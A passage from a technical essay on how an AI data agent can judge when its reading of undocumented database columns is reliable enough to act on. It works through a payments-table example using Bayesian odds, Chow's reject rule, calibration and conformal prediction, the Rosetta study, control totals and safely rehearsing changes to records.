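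Owners can be wrong too. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's knowledge may be incomplete or outdated, but their participants had memorised the correct meanings shortly before the test. The simulated users in ABISS never give incorrect clarifications, and those in BIRD-Interact take their answers from the reference solution. Studies like these probably overstate how much an agent gains by asking.

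Even a small error rate makes a difference. Suppose the owner of PAYHIST answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. The question about leaving the status then yields 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the owner confirms that the rows are test entries, the probability rises from 10% to only 50%, because a mistaken "yes" about real payments is as likely as a correct "yes" about test entries:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

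A "no" is more informative and lowers the probability to about 1%. An agent that gets an unexpected answer should therefore look for more evidence before relying on it.

The agent can ask the owner for an example, such as a particular payment they remember, and look it up in the data. It can also ask which years the answer applies to, since someone who joined in 2015 may never have worked with the older rows. A second person's opinion helps too, provided they didn't learn the meaning from the first. The agent should record who answered, when, and which rows the answer covers, because even a correct answer can go out of date.

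## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Documents go out of date and owners misremember, so an agent usually still has some doubt about a field when it has to act. Whether it should go ahead depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort it would take to learn more.

### A decision rule

The agent can decide in five steps:

1. List the rival readings, and keep some probability for a reading that isn't on the list.
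2. Estimate how probable each reading was before any evidence came in.
3. Adjust those probabilities for each piece of evidence.
4. Multiply the probability that the best reading is wrong by the cost of acting on it if it is. The result is the expected loss.
5. Act if the expected loss is lower than the cost of more evidence. Otherwise get the evidence, or decline to act if there is none to get.

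The third step uses Bayes' rule. With two rival readings, its simplest form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior and posterior odds compare the probabilities of the two readings before and after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first reading is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Odds of a to b mean a probability of a ÷ (a + b).

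In PAYHIST, the unit of AMT may have changed in 2012, or it may have stayed the same while the payments grew. Suppose the agent thinks unit changes are uncommon and sets the prior odds of one at 1 to 9. It then finds the hundredfold jump in the medians, which it judges 30 times as likely if the unit changed. The posterior odds are 30 to 9, so the probability that the unit changed is about 0.77.

Suppose also that asking the data's owner takes $30 of their time. If the agent is preparing a report and a wrong total would cost $100 to correct, the expected loss is 0.23 × $100, or $23. That is less than the cost of asking, so the agent can report the total and state its assumption beside it. But if the agent is about to reissue payments, and sending the wrong amounts would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $11,538, so it needs more evidence first.

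The agent then finds the routine that divides the later amounts by 100. If such a routine is 50 times as likely to exist when the unit changed as when it didn't, the odds become 1,500 to 9 and the probability rises to 0.994. Even then, the expected loss from reissuing the payments is $298, about ten times the cost of asking.

| Action | Cost of an error | Expected loss at 0.77 | Expected loss at 0.994 | Probability needed |
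|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report | $100 | $23 | $0.60 | more than 0.70 |
| Reissuing payments | $50,000 | $11,538 | $298 | more than 0.9994 |

### Chow's reject rule

The last column comes from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. Such a system picks the most probable category for each case, but rejects the case, meaning that it declines to classify it, if that probability is too low. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the costs of rejecting a case (w_r), classifying it correctly (w_c) and getting it wrong (w_e). The system should answer only if

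probability of error < (w_r − w_c) ÷ (w_e − w_c).

In the PAYHIST example, being right costs nothing and rejecting a case means asking the owner, which costs $30. The agent can therefore accept an error probability of up to 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3, for the report, but only 30 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0006, for the reissued payments. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of rejecting can vary from case to case. An agent needs that flexibility because an owner may answer one question in a minute and need a day in the archive for another.

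The agent only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. For the report, 0.77 and 0.95 lead to the same decision.

Badly inaccurate probability estimates can still put the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly set a stricter threshold for the kinds of field it has often misread, such as status codes.

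### How the estimates can go wrong

The PAYHIST probabilities and costs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often companies change the unit of a column, and the agent would have to guess the likelihood ratios too. If the jump were only 10 times as likely after a change of unit as without one, the probability would be 0.53 and the expected loss on the report $47, so the agent should ask. The decision about the payments is less sensitive to these guesses, because even a ratio of 300 for the jump would leave an expected loss of $1,456. The agent should try a range of plausible values to see whether the decision changes.

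A more serious mistake is to count the same evidence twice. AMT jumps in both the cheque rows and the branch rows, and an agent that multiplied the odds by 30 for each jump would get 900 to 9, a probability of 0.99. But the two jumps probably have the same cause. The agent should estimate how much more likely the second jump is under one reading than the other, given that the first has happened. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the probability rises only from 0.77 to 0.83.

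The conversion routine may not be independent evidence either. Its programmer might have had no documents and added the division after noticing the same jump. In that case a ratio of 50 is far too high.

The true reading may also be missing from the list. If one branch kept storing dollars for two months after the others had switched, neither "the unit changed at the new year" nor "the unit stayed the same" is right. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to readings it hasn't thought of. Evidence that only favours one listed reading over another can't raise the probability of any listed reading above 99%, so the expected loss from reissuing the payments can't fall below $500. To reduce that 1%, the agent needs a test that an unlisted reading would probably fail, such as a comparison with an independently kept total.

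Finally, more evidence often won't settle the question, although the rule assumes it will. If an owner who is right 90% of the time confirms that the unit changed, the odds rise ninefold to 1,500 to 1, but the expected loss is still $33. A second, equally fallible opinion would remove only part of that loss, so it might not be worth another $30.

### Different standards for reading and writing

Evidence that is good enough for reading a column can be too weak for changing it. Someone who doubts a total in a report can rerun the query, because the records are still there. But if an agent converts AMT to cents in place and is wrong about some rows, it overwrites the values that would have revealed the mistake. Other programs may then copy the new values before anyone notices.

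Saving a definition for later use also requires more evidence than using it once. If 12 monthly reports rely on the agent's reading of AMT and each wrong report costs $100, the expected loss at a probability of 0.77 is $277. The agent would need a probability above 0.975 to save the definition as fact, though below that it could still save it as an assumption.

Reducing the cost of an error can be easier than reducing its probability. Suppose the company holds the reissued payments for a day so that staff can cancel them, and this cuts the cost of an error from $50,000 to $5,000. If the agent's interpretation has a 0.994 probability of being correct, the expected loss falls to just under $30, and the agent may proceed. Testing the change on a copy of the data first can also lower the cost of an error.

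### Calibration and risk-coverage curves

An agent could let its language model supply the probabilities, but then the model's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. Expected calibration error measures how far off it is. To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If 60 answers have 90% confidence and 70% are right, and another 40 have 60% confidence and 55% are right, the error is

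0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to trust. A risk-coverage curve shows whether it can. Rank the answers by confidence, keep only the top part, and plot the error rate among those (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage). Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

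| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| 50% | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| 75% | 13 of 75 | 17% |
| 100% | 25 of 100 | 25% |

If the confidence scores carried no information, the risk would be about 25% at every level of coverage.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) measured both properties on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini reviewed and optionally revised its own queries, then stated its confidence. Its average confidence was 97%, but only 46.8% of the queries were right. An agent that used this confidence in the decision rule would calculate an expected loss of $3 on the $100 report instead of the true $53.

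Richardson also compared signals by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. Checking whether a query ran and returned rows scored exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, because wrong queries usually run too. Agreement among eight attempts at the same question scored 0.675. Asking a separate model to judge the query scored 0.72 to 0.78, and combining judge models from two companies scored 0.82.

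The combined score was also well calibrated, with an error of 0.03, but only after Richardson fitted it to questions with known answers. At one setting, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong, which is a lot for any use where errors have serious consequences. Smaller models trained as judges scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases like those in their training data and about 0.66 on new ones, so a company can't expect a judge trained on its documented databases to work as well on an undocumented one.

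### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores like these into a guarantee about the error rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* to decide when a model choosing the tables and columns for a query should stop. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to recognise where its answer first goes wrong, because after specialised training the model's own probabilities were close to 1 whether it was right or wrong.

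The method sets the cut-off using examples with known answers. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that a classifier gave to the true label, either "mistake" or "no mistake", so a high score means the classifier did badly. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. In a new case, the method keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the method is guaranteed to keep the true label at least 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues combined the classifiers from five layers of the model, which weakened the guarantee to 80%. They stopped the model whenever the combined result included "mistake".

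On the BIRD questions, the model chose exactly the right tables 79.7% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could stop instead of answering, it answered 68.1% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of those. On 12.8% of the questions, it stopped even though it would have been right. A second model that could overrule the stops cut needless stops to 2.2%, but accuracy fell to 90.8%.

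This method is hard to apply to an undocumented database because it requires access to the model's internal activity and a supply of questions with known answers from the same source. Chen and colleagues also assume that the new questions resemble the training questions, which may not hold for an unfamiliar schema. The guarantee holds only on average, so if one column in ten is overloaded, a method could miss every mistake on the overloaded columns and still meet a 90% target overall.

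The guarantee also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a conformal method to keep a system from returning wrong answers on more than 10% of all questions. They labelled queries as right or wrong with the usual execution test on one database. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing those labels. By their judgement, the systems returned wrong answers on 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions.

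A stricter test compared the results on many versions of each database to catch chance matches, but it did not solve the problem. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed and judged only about 37% of the answers that failed to be wrong. A certificate for an agent's reading of PAYHIST would have the same weakness if someone had checked the training examples only against recent rows, where treating every amount as cents gives the right total.

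### How Rosetta grades its evidence

Helwig (2026), in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, gives the most direct test of these ideas on undocumented columns. Rosetta, Helwig's system, tries to work out what columns mean from their values and declines when the evidence is weak. Its profiler has three stages:

1. It computes statistics on up to 5,000 values per column, such as lengths, kinds of characters, separators, ranges and possible sentinel values.
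2. It compares the column with 26 known patterns. A match confirmed by a checksum gets a confidence of at least 0.95, while a match on format alone gets at most 0.85.
3. If nothing matches, a language model may propose a name for the pattern and a rule that the values should follow. The program accepts the proposal only if the rule isn't trivial and fits at least 90% of the sampled values.

Rosetta then grades each claim about a column by the best evidence for it. Each grade caps the claim's stored confidence, even if the model's own confidence is higher.

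| Grade | Best evidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's inference from the profile alone | 0.50 |
| 1 | Values that match a known pattern | 0.60 |
| 2 | A document that is only related to the claim | 0.70 |
| 3 | Consistent neighbouring columns | 0.75 |
| 4 | Values that pass a checksum | 0.85 |
| 5 | A document that directly states the meaning | 0.90 |
| 6 | At least three accepted queries and no rejections | 0.95 |
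| 7 | A person's explicit approval | 1.00 |

A checksum ranks below a clear document because it shows only what kind of number a column holds. Valid card numbers, for example, could belong to customers or staff. The cap for a person's approval seems too generous, since owners make mistakes. It is also the only cap above the 0.9994 needed to reissue the PAYHIST payments, so under this scheme one person's approval is the only evidence that could authorise them.

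### What Rosetta recovered without names

Helwig replaced all the table and column names in 11 BIRD databases with meaningless ones and withheld the documentation. The test compared Rosetta with the same language model used directly (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and with pattern matching alone, on 680 columns. The scores are the share of the important words in BIRD's own documentation that each method recovered, counting only the columns it described:

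| Method | Columns described | Full field name | Description | Meanings of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 100% | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| Model alone | 94% | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| Rosetta | 42% | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.292 |

Rosetta's field-name score is more than double that of the model alone, but the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.41. Of the three differences between Rosetta and the model alone, only the one for codes is clearly above zero. The scores understate how much meaning each method recovered because correct paraphrases get no credit. Even descriptions that a judge considered fully correct averaged only 0.55.

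In a separate comparison, the model alone scored 0.752 on field names when it could see the abbreviated names and 0.074 when it couldn't. Helwig doesn't explain why the 0.074 is so much lower than the 0.223 in the main test. By either figure, most of the model's apparent understanding of the columns came from their names. Its score for the meanings of codes, which depends more on the values, fell only from 0.296 to 0.243 when the names were hidden.

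The table overstates how well Rosetta describes columns because it averages each method over a different set of columns. On the 283 columns that both Rosetta and the model alone described, Rosetta's descriptions were worse by 0.088 and its code meanings by 0.043. Its advantage in the table came from choosing which columns to describe. The model alone adequately described 48.4% of the columns that Rosetta chose to describe, but only 11.2% of those it declined.

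The profiler's evidence affected whether Rosetta described a column. It described 55% of the columns where the profiler had found a known structure and 29% of the others. Because it left many columns undescribed, it made about 4.0 false statements per 100 columns, compared with 7.5 for the model alone. When it did describe a column, its description was no less likely than the model's to contain a false statement.

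### Asking a model to decline and making it decline

How often Rosetta declined to describe a column depended on the model. Rosetta relied only on a prompt instruction to flag columns whose purpose was unclear, which Gemini often did. When Helwig switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of columns Rosetta described rose from 42% to 82%, and it was no longer more likely to describe a column when it had evidence. It mistook a column of football players' heights for body weights in kilograms.

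Helwig then moved the decision into code. The program now refuses any description of a column for which the profiler has found no known structure, whatever the model writes. Helwig recorded six predictions before building the rule, then tested it on the two earlier models and a third:

| Model | Described, prompt only | Described, rule in code | Score before | Score after | Descriptions withdrawn |
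|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 28% | 0.338 | 0.333 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 34% | 0.173 | 0.248 | 289 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% | 0.210 | 0.257 | 295 |

The rule made the three models much more alike and improved the average quality of descriptions from the two models that had been guessing. It mostly hurt Gemini's results, because Gemini had already declined to describe the weakest cases, and the 99 descriptions the rule withdrew were about as good as the ones it kept.

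A test on medical codes shows more clearly why a rule written into the software matters. Diagnosis codes follow a published system, and Gemini decoded 95.5% of them correctly. The drug codes are arbitrary registry numbers, so nobody can work out a drug from its code. Gemini attempted none of the 44 drug codes, Haiku attempted 25 and Sonnet attempted 43, and most of Sonnet's answers were wrong. Without Rosetta, Sonnet read the code for a stomach-acid drug as a blood-pressure tablet. A rule that blocked this type of code stopped all three models from guessing, without withholding any diagnoses.

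The 7 in PAYHIST's STAT column is as arbitrary as a drug code. A program could therefore reject an agent's definition of any in-house code unless the agent cites a document, another program or a person.

### What the evidence grades contributed

Helwig found that the grades were not the reason for Rosetta's caution. In the BIRD study, the program stored every column description at grade 0, whatever the evidence, so the higher grades could not have affected the result.

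The grades also made little difference when Rosetta used its reconstructed descriptions to answer questions. Removing all the caps changed the outcome of one question in 41. Adding the grade-related measures to a trained selector, used to decide which answers to release, hardly improved its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. In Rosetta's own ranking, the largest contribution came from whether the query ran and returned a plausible result.

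The rule in code uses one distinction from the scale, between no structural evidence and some. The finer steps had no measurable benefit in these tests, though they give catalog reviewers a reason for each confidence figure. The tests also had almost no cases for some grades. BIRD has no columns with checksums, and when Helwig scanned 39,157 columns of public data, only three passed a checksum test.

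### When a simple threshold is enough

A simpler approach is to ask the model for its confidence, or have it answer several times and measure how often the answers agree, and decline to answer when the score is below a threshold. Helwig compared both methods with Rosetta on Spider, an older set of database questions with simple schemas. With readable names, the model alone was right 92% of the time, so a more elaborate system had little room to improve accuracy.

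When Helwig removed the names, accuracy fell to about 40% and the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. On a scale where 0 means every right answer is ranked above every wrong one and 1 means the ranking is random, Rosetta scored 0.11, stated confidence 0.41 and agreement 0.47. But the model alone wrote better queries than Rosetta, which outweighed Rosetta's better ranking. When each system answered half the questions, 56% of the answers chosen by agreement were right, compared with 44% of Rosetta's.

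The simple threshold failed on the harder BIRD databases without names because the model tended to repeat the same wrong query. Ranking answers by agreement was therefore worse than ranking them at random. Richardson found a milder form of this problem with readable names. Agreement was least informative on the simpler questions, where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

A simple threshold is reasonable when the names are readable, the model is usually right and mistakes do little harm. It is risky for a reused column like FAX, because several attempts may all rely on the misleading name.

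If a company has a record of which past answers were right, it can do better than either approach. A selector trained on ordinary signals, such as stated confidence and query complexity, ranked Spider answers better than Rosetta did, scoring 0.27 against Rosetta's 0.39 on the same scale. An undocumented database has no such record at first, but users' corrections can gradually supply one.

### The cost of declining too often

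An agent can avoid every error by never answering, so its error rate means little without the share of questions it answers. On the BIRD databases without names or hints, Rosetta answered 21 of 379 questions, 4 correctly and 17 incorrectly. The model alone answered all 379, 32 correctly and 347 incorrectly. Rosetta therefore gave 330 fewer wrong answers and 28 fewer right ones. Answering everything would be the better policy only if the benefit of a right answer were more than about 12 times the harm of a wrong one.

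According to a formula cited by Liu and colleagues, a system that gets a share μ of questions wrong must decline at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of all questions to bring its error rate on the rest down to α. For example, a system that is wrong 30% of the time must decline at least 22% of questions to reach a 10% error rate. This minimum assumes the system can identify its errors perfectly, so real systems have to decline more.

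Asking for confirmation can save some of the good answers that an agent would otherwise withhold. Rosetta has three options, which are to answer, to ask the user to confirm, and to refuse. In 1,082 tests on Spider, with varying amounts of documentation, it chose as follows:

| Rosetta's choice | Questions | Queries that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 640 | 86% |
| Ask for confirmation | 283 | 41% |
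| Refuse | 159 | under 1% |

Refusing the whole middle group would have discarded about 116 correct queries. But confirmation, like stating assumptions, works only if the user can recognise a mistake.

An agent can also decline to interpret part of a column. If it has good evidence that REF holds cheque numbers in the C rows but hasn't yet found the branch list, it can answer questions about cheques and decline those about the B rows. A single confidence figure for REF would hide that difference. Helwig's test scored one description per column, so it doesn't show how well Rosetta would handle an overloaded field. An agent that expects overloaded fields should store its confidence separately for each value of the discriminator, and for each period if the meaning changed over time.

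## Testing an interpretation before relying on it

Suppose an agent believes that every amount in PAYHIST is in cents. It checks 50 payments from 2019, and all of them seem sensible as cents. This doesn't help it rule out the main rival reading, that the unit changed to cents in 2012, because payments from 2019 are in cents under both readings. A test is informative only if the rival readings predict different results. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, express this as expected information gain, which is zero for any test on which all the candidates agree.

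### Finding a test that separates the readings

The agent can proceed in four steps:

1. Write down the rival readings and the result each one predicts, before running anything.
2. Look for a query on which the predictions differ by more than ordinary data errors could explain.
3. Run it, and lower the probability of any reading whose prediction failed.
4. Repeat the test on data that played no part in forming the reading.

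Writing the predictions down first stops the agent from adjusting them to fit the result. The last step matters because the agent proposed a change of unit after seeing the medians jump in 2012, so those medians can't also test that idea.

Agents often consider only one reading. *ACTS-SQL* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted products whose description contained the word "Electronics". The model assumed that the text had to match exactly, and it made the match stricter with each repair instead of revisiting that assumption. ACTS-SQL keeps alternative interpretations as branches of a tree and returns to an earlier branch when one fails. With GPT-5, it raised accuracy on real queries to a ByteDance logging service from 36.8% to 53.6%, although its tools for inspecting columns and repairing syntax may account for some of the gain. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) gives one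 interpretation of a question to a separate agent, which must find a valid one that is genuinely different or report that none exists.

People also tend to test only the cases they expect to work. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to discover it. Many guessed "increasing by two" and tried only triples like 8, 10, 12, but the rule was any three ascending numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), participants who more often tried triples that broke their own guess found the rule sooner and more often. The paper also measures how often language models try such triples. But a triple that fits the guess can also disprove it, if the true rule is narrower. The guess "every amount is in cents" is broader than the true rule, so checking a payment from 2009 can disprove it.

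If two queries return the same results on the existing data, an agent can make up data on which they differ. In *DPC* (2026), a tester agent receives two candidate queries and must produce rows on which their results differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues built tiny databases for the same purpose and showed them to people who couldn't read SQL. One question asked for the first names of students with both a cat and a dog. A faulty query looked for first names found among both cat owners and dog owners. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query wrongly returns "Alice".

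Eleven non-programmers chose the result they thought was right for each tiny database, and a program used their choices to infer which query they meant. To allow for mistakes, the program lowered the probability of queries that conflicted with their choices instead of discarding them. The queries it selected were right for 75% of 240 questions, the same as for the database experts who had written the original answers. The model's own first choices were right for 59%.

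An agent could ask PAYHIST's owner whether a 2011 payment with an AMT of 150 and a 2013 payment with an AMT of 15,000 add up to $300, $151.50 or $15,150. Without any discussion of units, the answer would show whether AMT changed from dollars to cents between the two payments, was always in cents, or was always in dollars. The made-up rows only show how these readings differ, so the agent still needs the owner to say which total is right. Without the owner, it needs real rows and an independent figure to compare them with.

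### Checking PAYHIST against a ledger

A control total is an independently kept sum or count that a correct interpretation must reproduce. Suppose the company's accountants fill in a ledger from bank statements, and its total for the same payments is $1,395,000.

| Reading of AMT | Predicted total | Difference from the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| All cents | $949,500 | −$445,500 |
| All dollars | $94,950,000 | +$93,555,000 |
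| Dollars before 2012, cents afterwards | $1,395,000 | none |

The ledger's figures match the third reading but not the first two. The agent should first check that the ledger covers the same dates and treats voided payments the same way, and find out where its figures come from. If the accountants produce them by running the CONVERT-AMT routine on PAYHIST, they will match any reading copied from that routine, even if the routine is wrong.

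A wrong reading can also match the total by accident. Suppose the company had switched to yen instead of cents in 2012. A dollar bought about 80 yen that year but more than 120 in 2015. If the rate averaged 100 over the later payments, dividing them by 100 would give the same overall total as converting them from yen, $1,395,000.

Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose an agent dates the switch from dollars to cents one month too early. Payments in December 2011 add up to $5,000, but the agent reads them as $50, so the agent's overall total is $4,950 too low. If a faulty join in the same query also counts $4,950 of later payments twice, the total matches the ledger to the dollar.

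Monthly totals around the change would expose both errors:

```sql
SELECT EXTRACT(YEAR FROM POST_DT) AS yr,
       EXTRACT(MONTH FROM POST_DT) AS mon,
       SUM(AMT) AS stored_sum
FROM PAYHIST
WHERE POST_DT >= DATE '2011-11-01'
  AND POST_DT < DATE '2012-03-01'
GROUP BY EXTRACT(YEAR FROM POST_DT), EXTRACT(MONTH FROM POST_DT);
```

| Month | Stored sum | Ledger | Cents from January | Cents from December | Yen from January |
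|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | 4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| December 2011 | 5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| January 2012 | 510,000 | $5,100 | $5,100 | $5,100 | $6,375 |
| February 2012 | 496,000 | $4,960 | $4,960 | $4,960 | $6,200 |

Only one reading matches in all four months. Checking each month separately prevents errors in different months from cancelling out, and it prevents an average exchange rate from making the yen reading appear to fit.

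Small errors are also easier to see in monthly totals than in the overall total. Suppose one branch kept storing dollars for two months after the change and took in $300 a month. An agent that divides everything from January onwards by 100 will undercount revenue by $297 in each of those months. The shortfall is only 0.04% of the overall total, which most people would attribute to rounding, but it is nearly 6% of January's total.

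Matching a total proves less if the agent used that total to choose its reading. An agent that tried every date for the switch and kept the one that fitted best would get a close match even if no date was right. The agent could instead choose the date using the ledger's figures for one branch, then test that date on the other branches.

### Tests without a control total

Accounting rules can also test an interpretation. An account's opening balance plus the money paid in minus the money paid out must equal its closing balance. If an account opens at 20,000, takes in 5,000, pays out 8,000 and closes at 17,000, an agent that has confused the two middle columns will predict a closing balance of 23,000 and see its mistake. The rule doesn't test the unit, because it holds whether all four figures are in dollars or cents. A similar rule distinguishes the two "points" columns in the motor-racing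 database. In seasons when every result counts towards the championship, a driver's points from each race must add up to the last running total, but the running totals don't. The agent has to leave out many seasons before 1991 in which only a driver's best results counted, because the race points could add up to more than the final total.

An agent can also try to reproduce an old report. If the report for 2013 lists 480 payments worth $65,300, a query based on the right reading should return both numbers. The agent needs reports from before and after any suspected change in a column's meaning. If amounts were in cents only until 2015, for example, an agent that assumes they are always in cents can still reproduce the 2013 report. A mismatch doesn't always mean the reading is wrong, because clerks may have corrected or overwritten records since the report came out.

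The agent can test its interpretation on a held-out period by developing it on payments up to 2018 and then predicting what the 2019 payments will look like. For the REF column, it might predict that every C row has a six-digit number and every B row has one of the 42 known branch codes. Rows that arrive after the agent has settled on its interpretation are an even better test, because it can't have seen them. If a 43rd branch code appears, the agent has to find out whether the company opened a branch or started using the column for something else.

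Other relations should hold however the agent writes its query. The cheque payments and the branch payments should add up to all the payments. The number of rows where STAT is 7 plus the number where it isn't should be 10,000. If it isn't, some rows probably have no status, because SQL leaves nulls out of both counts. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) stored the same facts under several schemas, asked models the same questions about each, and counted how often the answers agreed. An agent can run a similar test by splitting REF into two columns in a view, repeating its question there, and comparing the answers. These checks can expose a faulty query even when nobody knows the right answer, but they don't expose a misreading that the agent applies consistently. If it treats every amount as cents, for example, its cheque and branch totals will still add up to its overall total of $949,500.

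Finally, the agent should look at the rows that contradict its interpretation. If a rule fits 9,950 of 10,000 rows, the other 50 could be typing errors, which tend to be scattered. If most of the 50 come from one branch or one month, they probably follow a different rule. In the Argo-Bench membership task, Claude Opus 5.5 found the seven-day grace period by sorting the orders that contradicted its rule.

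### Queries that run and answers that agree

Running without an error is very weak evidence that a query is correct. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that 658 of one model's 667 wrong queries on BIRD, and 168 of its 170 on Spider, were valid SQL that didn't answer the question.

Many systems generate several queries and check whether they agree. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) measures confidence in a query as the share of sampled queries that return the same result. *ReToolSQL* (2026) samples 16 queries, discards those that fail or return nothing, and picks one from the largest group with the same result. The argument for relying on agreement is that correct queries return the same result more often than wrong ones, whose errors tend to differ.

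That argument is fair for slips, such as a filter that only one sample omits. But if all 16 samples start from the same few recent rows of PAYHIST, they may well all interpret AMT as cents and return $949,500. Their agreement then adds almost nothing, because the same rows misled them all. Discarding empty results can also remove the right answer. If an auditor asks for branch payments with an invalid branch code, the correct list may be empty.

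Agreement between samples was a poor signal of correctness even on BIRD, which documents its columns. Richardson's score of 0.675 was for samples that produced the identical query. Agreement between results scored only 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) draws on this work to point out that checking an answer can be more informative than counting the samples that agree with it.

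### Rehearsing a change to records

Changing records calls for further precautions. Suppose the agent wants to convert PAYHIST's early amounts to cents, so that the whole column uses one unit. It should work in this order:

1. Run the change on a copy of the table.
2. Compare the number of changed rows and the new sums with written predictions.
3. Change a small batch of the live records.
4. Check the reports and programs that use them.
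5. Change the rest, keeping a tested way to reverse everything.

The predictions are easy to work out:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rows changed | | 3,000 |
| Sum of AMT before 2012 | 450,000 | 45,000,000 |
| Sum of AMT from 2012 | 94,500,000 | 94,500,000 |
| Sum of the whole column | 94,950,000 | 139,500,000 |

If the agent expects an update to change 3,000 rows and it changes 3,002, the agent should stop and find the extra two. It may have written "up to 1 January 2012" instead of "before 1 January 2012" and so converted two amounts that were already in cents.

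Even if the copy is perfect, the change can cause damage elsewhere. The monthly report's CONVERT-AMT routine either divides by 100 or doesn't, depending on the date. Once the agent has converted December 2011, the report will print $500,000 for that month instead of $5,000. Converting a single month is enough to reveal this, and the agent can then arrange for someone to change the report at the same time as the data.

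Converting AMT in small batches leaves some early rows in cents and others in dollars until the last batch is finished, which makes the column harder to read than before. If the agent runs the same batch twice, it multiplies the amounts by 100 again. It would be safer to put the converted amounts in a new column, AMT_CENTS, and leave AMT unchanged. The programs can then move to the new column one at a time, and reversing the change means deleting that column.

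If the agent does have to overwrite AMT, it should first plan how to undo the change. PAYHIST has no declared key, so a list of old amounts wouldn't show which rows they came from. Restoring a full copy of the table a week later would erase the payments posted since the copy was made. The agent should therefore save a row identifier with each old amount and test the restoration on a copy before it changes the live table.

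Restoring a database to its old state doesn't undo every effect of a change. It can't bring back a payment the company has sent, or recall a letter to a customer, a tax return, or a file that another company has downloaded. People may also have made decisions based on the wrong figures. The agent can try to correct these things, but it needs other people to cooperate. The agent therefore has to run any test that could show the action is a mistake before it acts.

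### Designing a test of the agent

An organisation can also test the agent itself before trusting it with real records. The test requires a database whose meanings somebody knows but the agent can't look up.

Testers can hide the names and descriptions in a documented database, as Helwig did to test Rosetta, and then check the agent's interpretation against the documentation. The values may still identify the database, since a model that sees a list of Formula 1 drivers can recall the usual schema. Testers should therefore prefer private data or change the recognisable values too.

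Testers can also check an agent by planting an overloaded field. For example, they can take a payments table with separate columns for cheque numbers and branch codes, merge the two columns into one, and hide the originals. They can also divide the amounts before some date by 100 to imitate a change of unit. Some tables should have no planted fault, to catch an agent that finds every planted fault by calling every column overloaded.

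Testers can also build pairs of databases that look alike but need different readings. In one version of PAYHIST, the amounts jump in 2012 because the unit changed. In the other, they jump because the company switched from small customers to very large ones, and payments really did grow a hundredfold. The ledger in each version is consistent with the true explanation. An agent that always assumes a change of unit will be right about half the databases but never about both in a pair, so it is better to give credit only when the agent gets both right. A few pairs should have no ledger or other evidence that distinguishes the two databases, so that the correct response is to decline or ask.

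The answer key should come from a source other than a person's reading of the tables the agent has to interpret. Argo-Bench keeps its simulator's record of events for this reason, and SynthCorp keeps a hidden event log. Most older benchmarks rely on reference queries that people wrote, and researchers have spent several years studying how much this matters.

### From one database to many

Execution accuracy usually relies on one database. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) uses a small collection of databases instead. A database distinguishes two queries if they return different results on it. For example, only a database that includes somebody aged exactly 34 can distinguish "34 or over" from "over 34".

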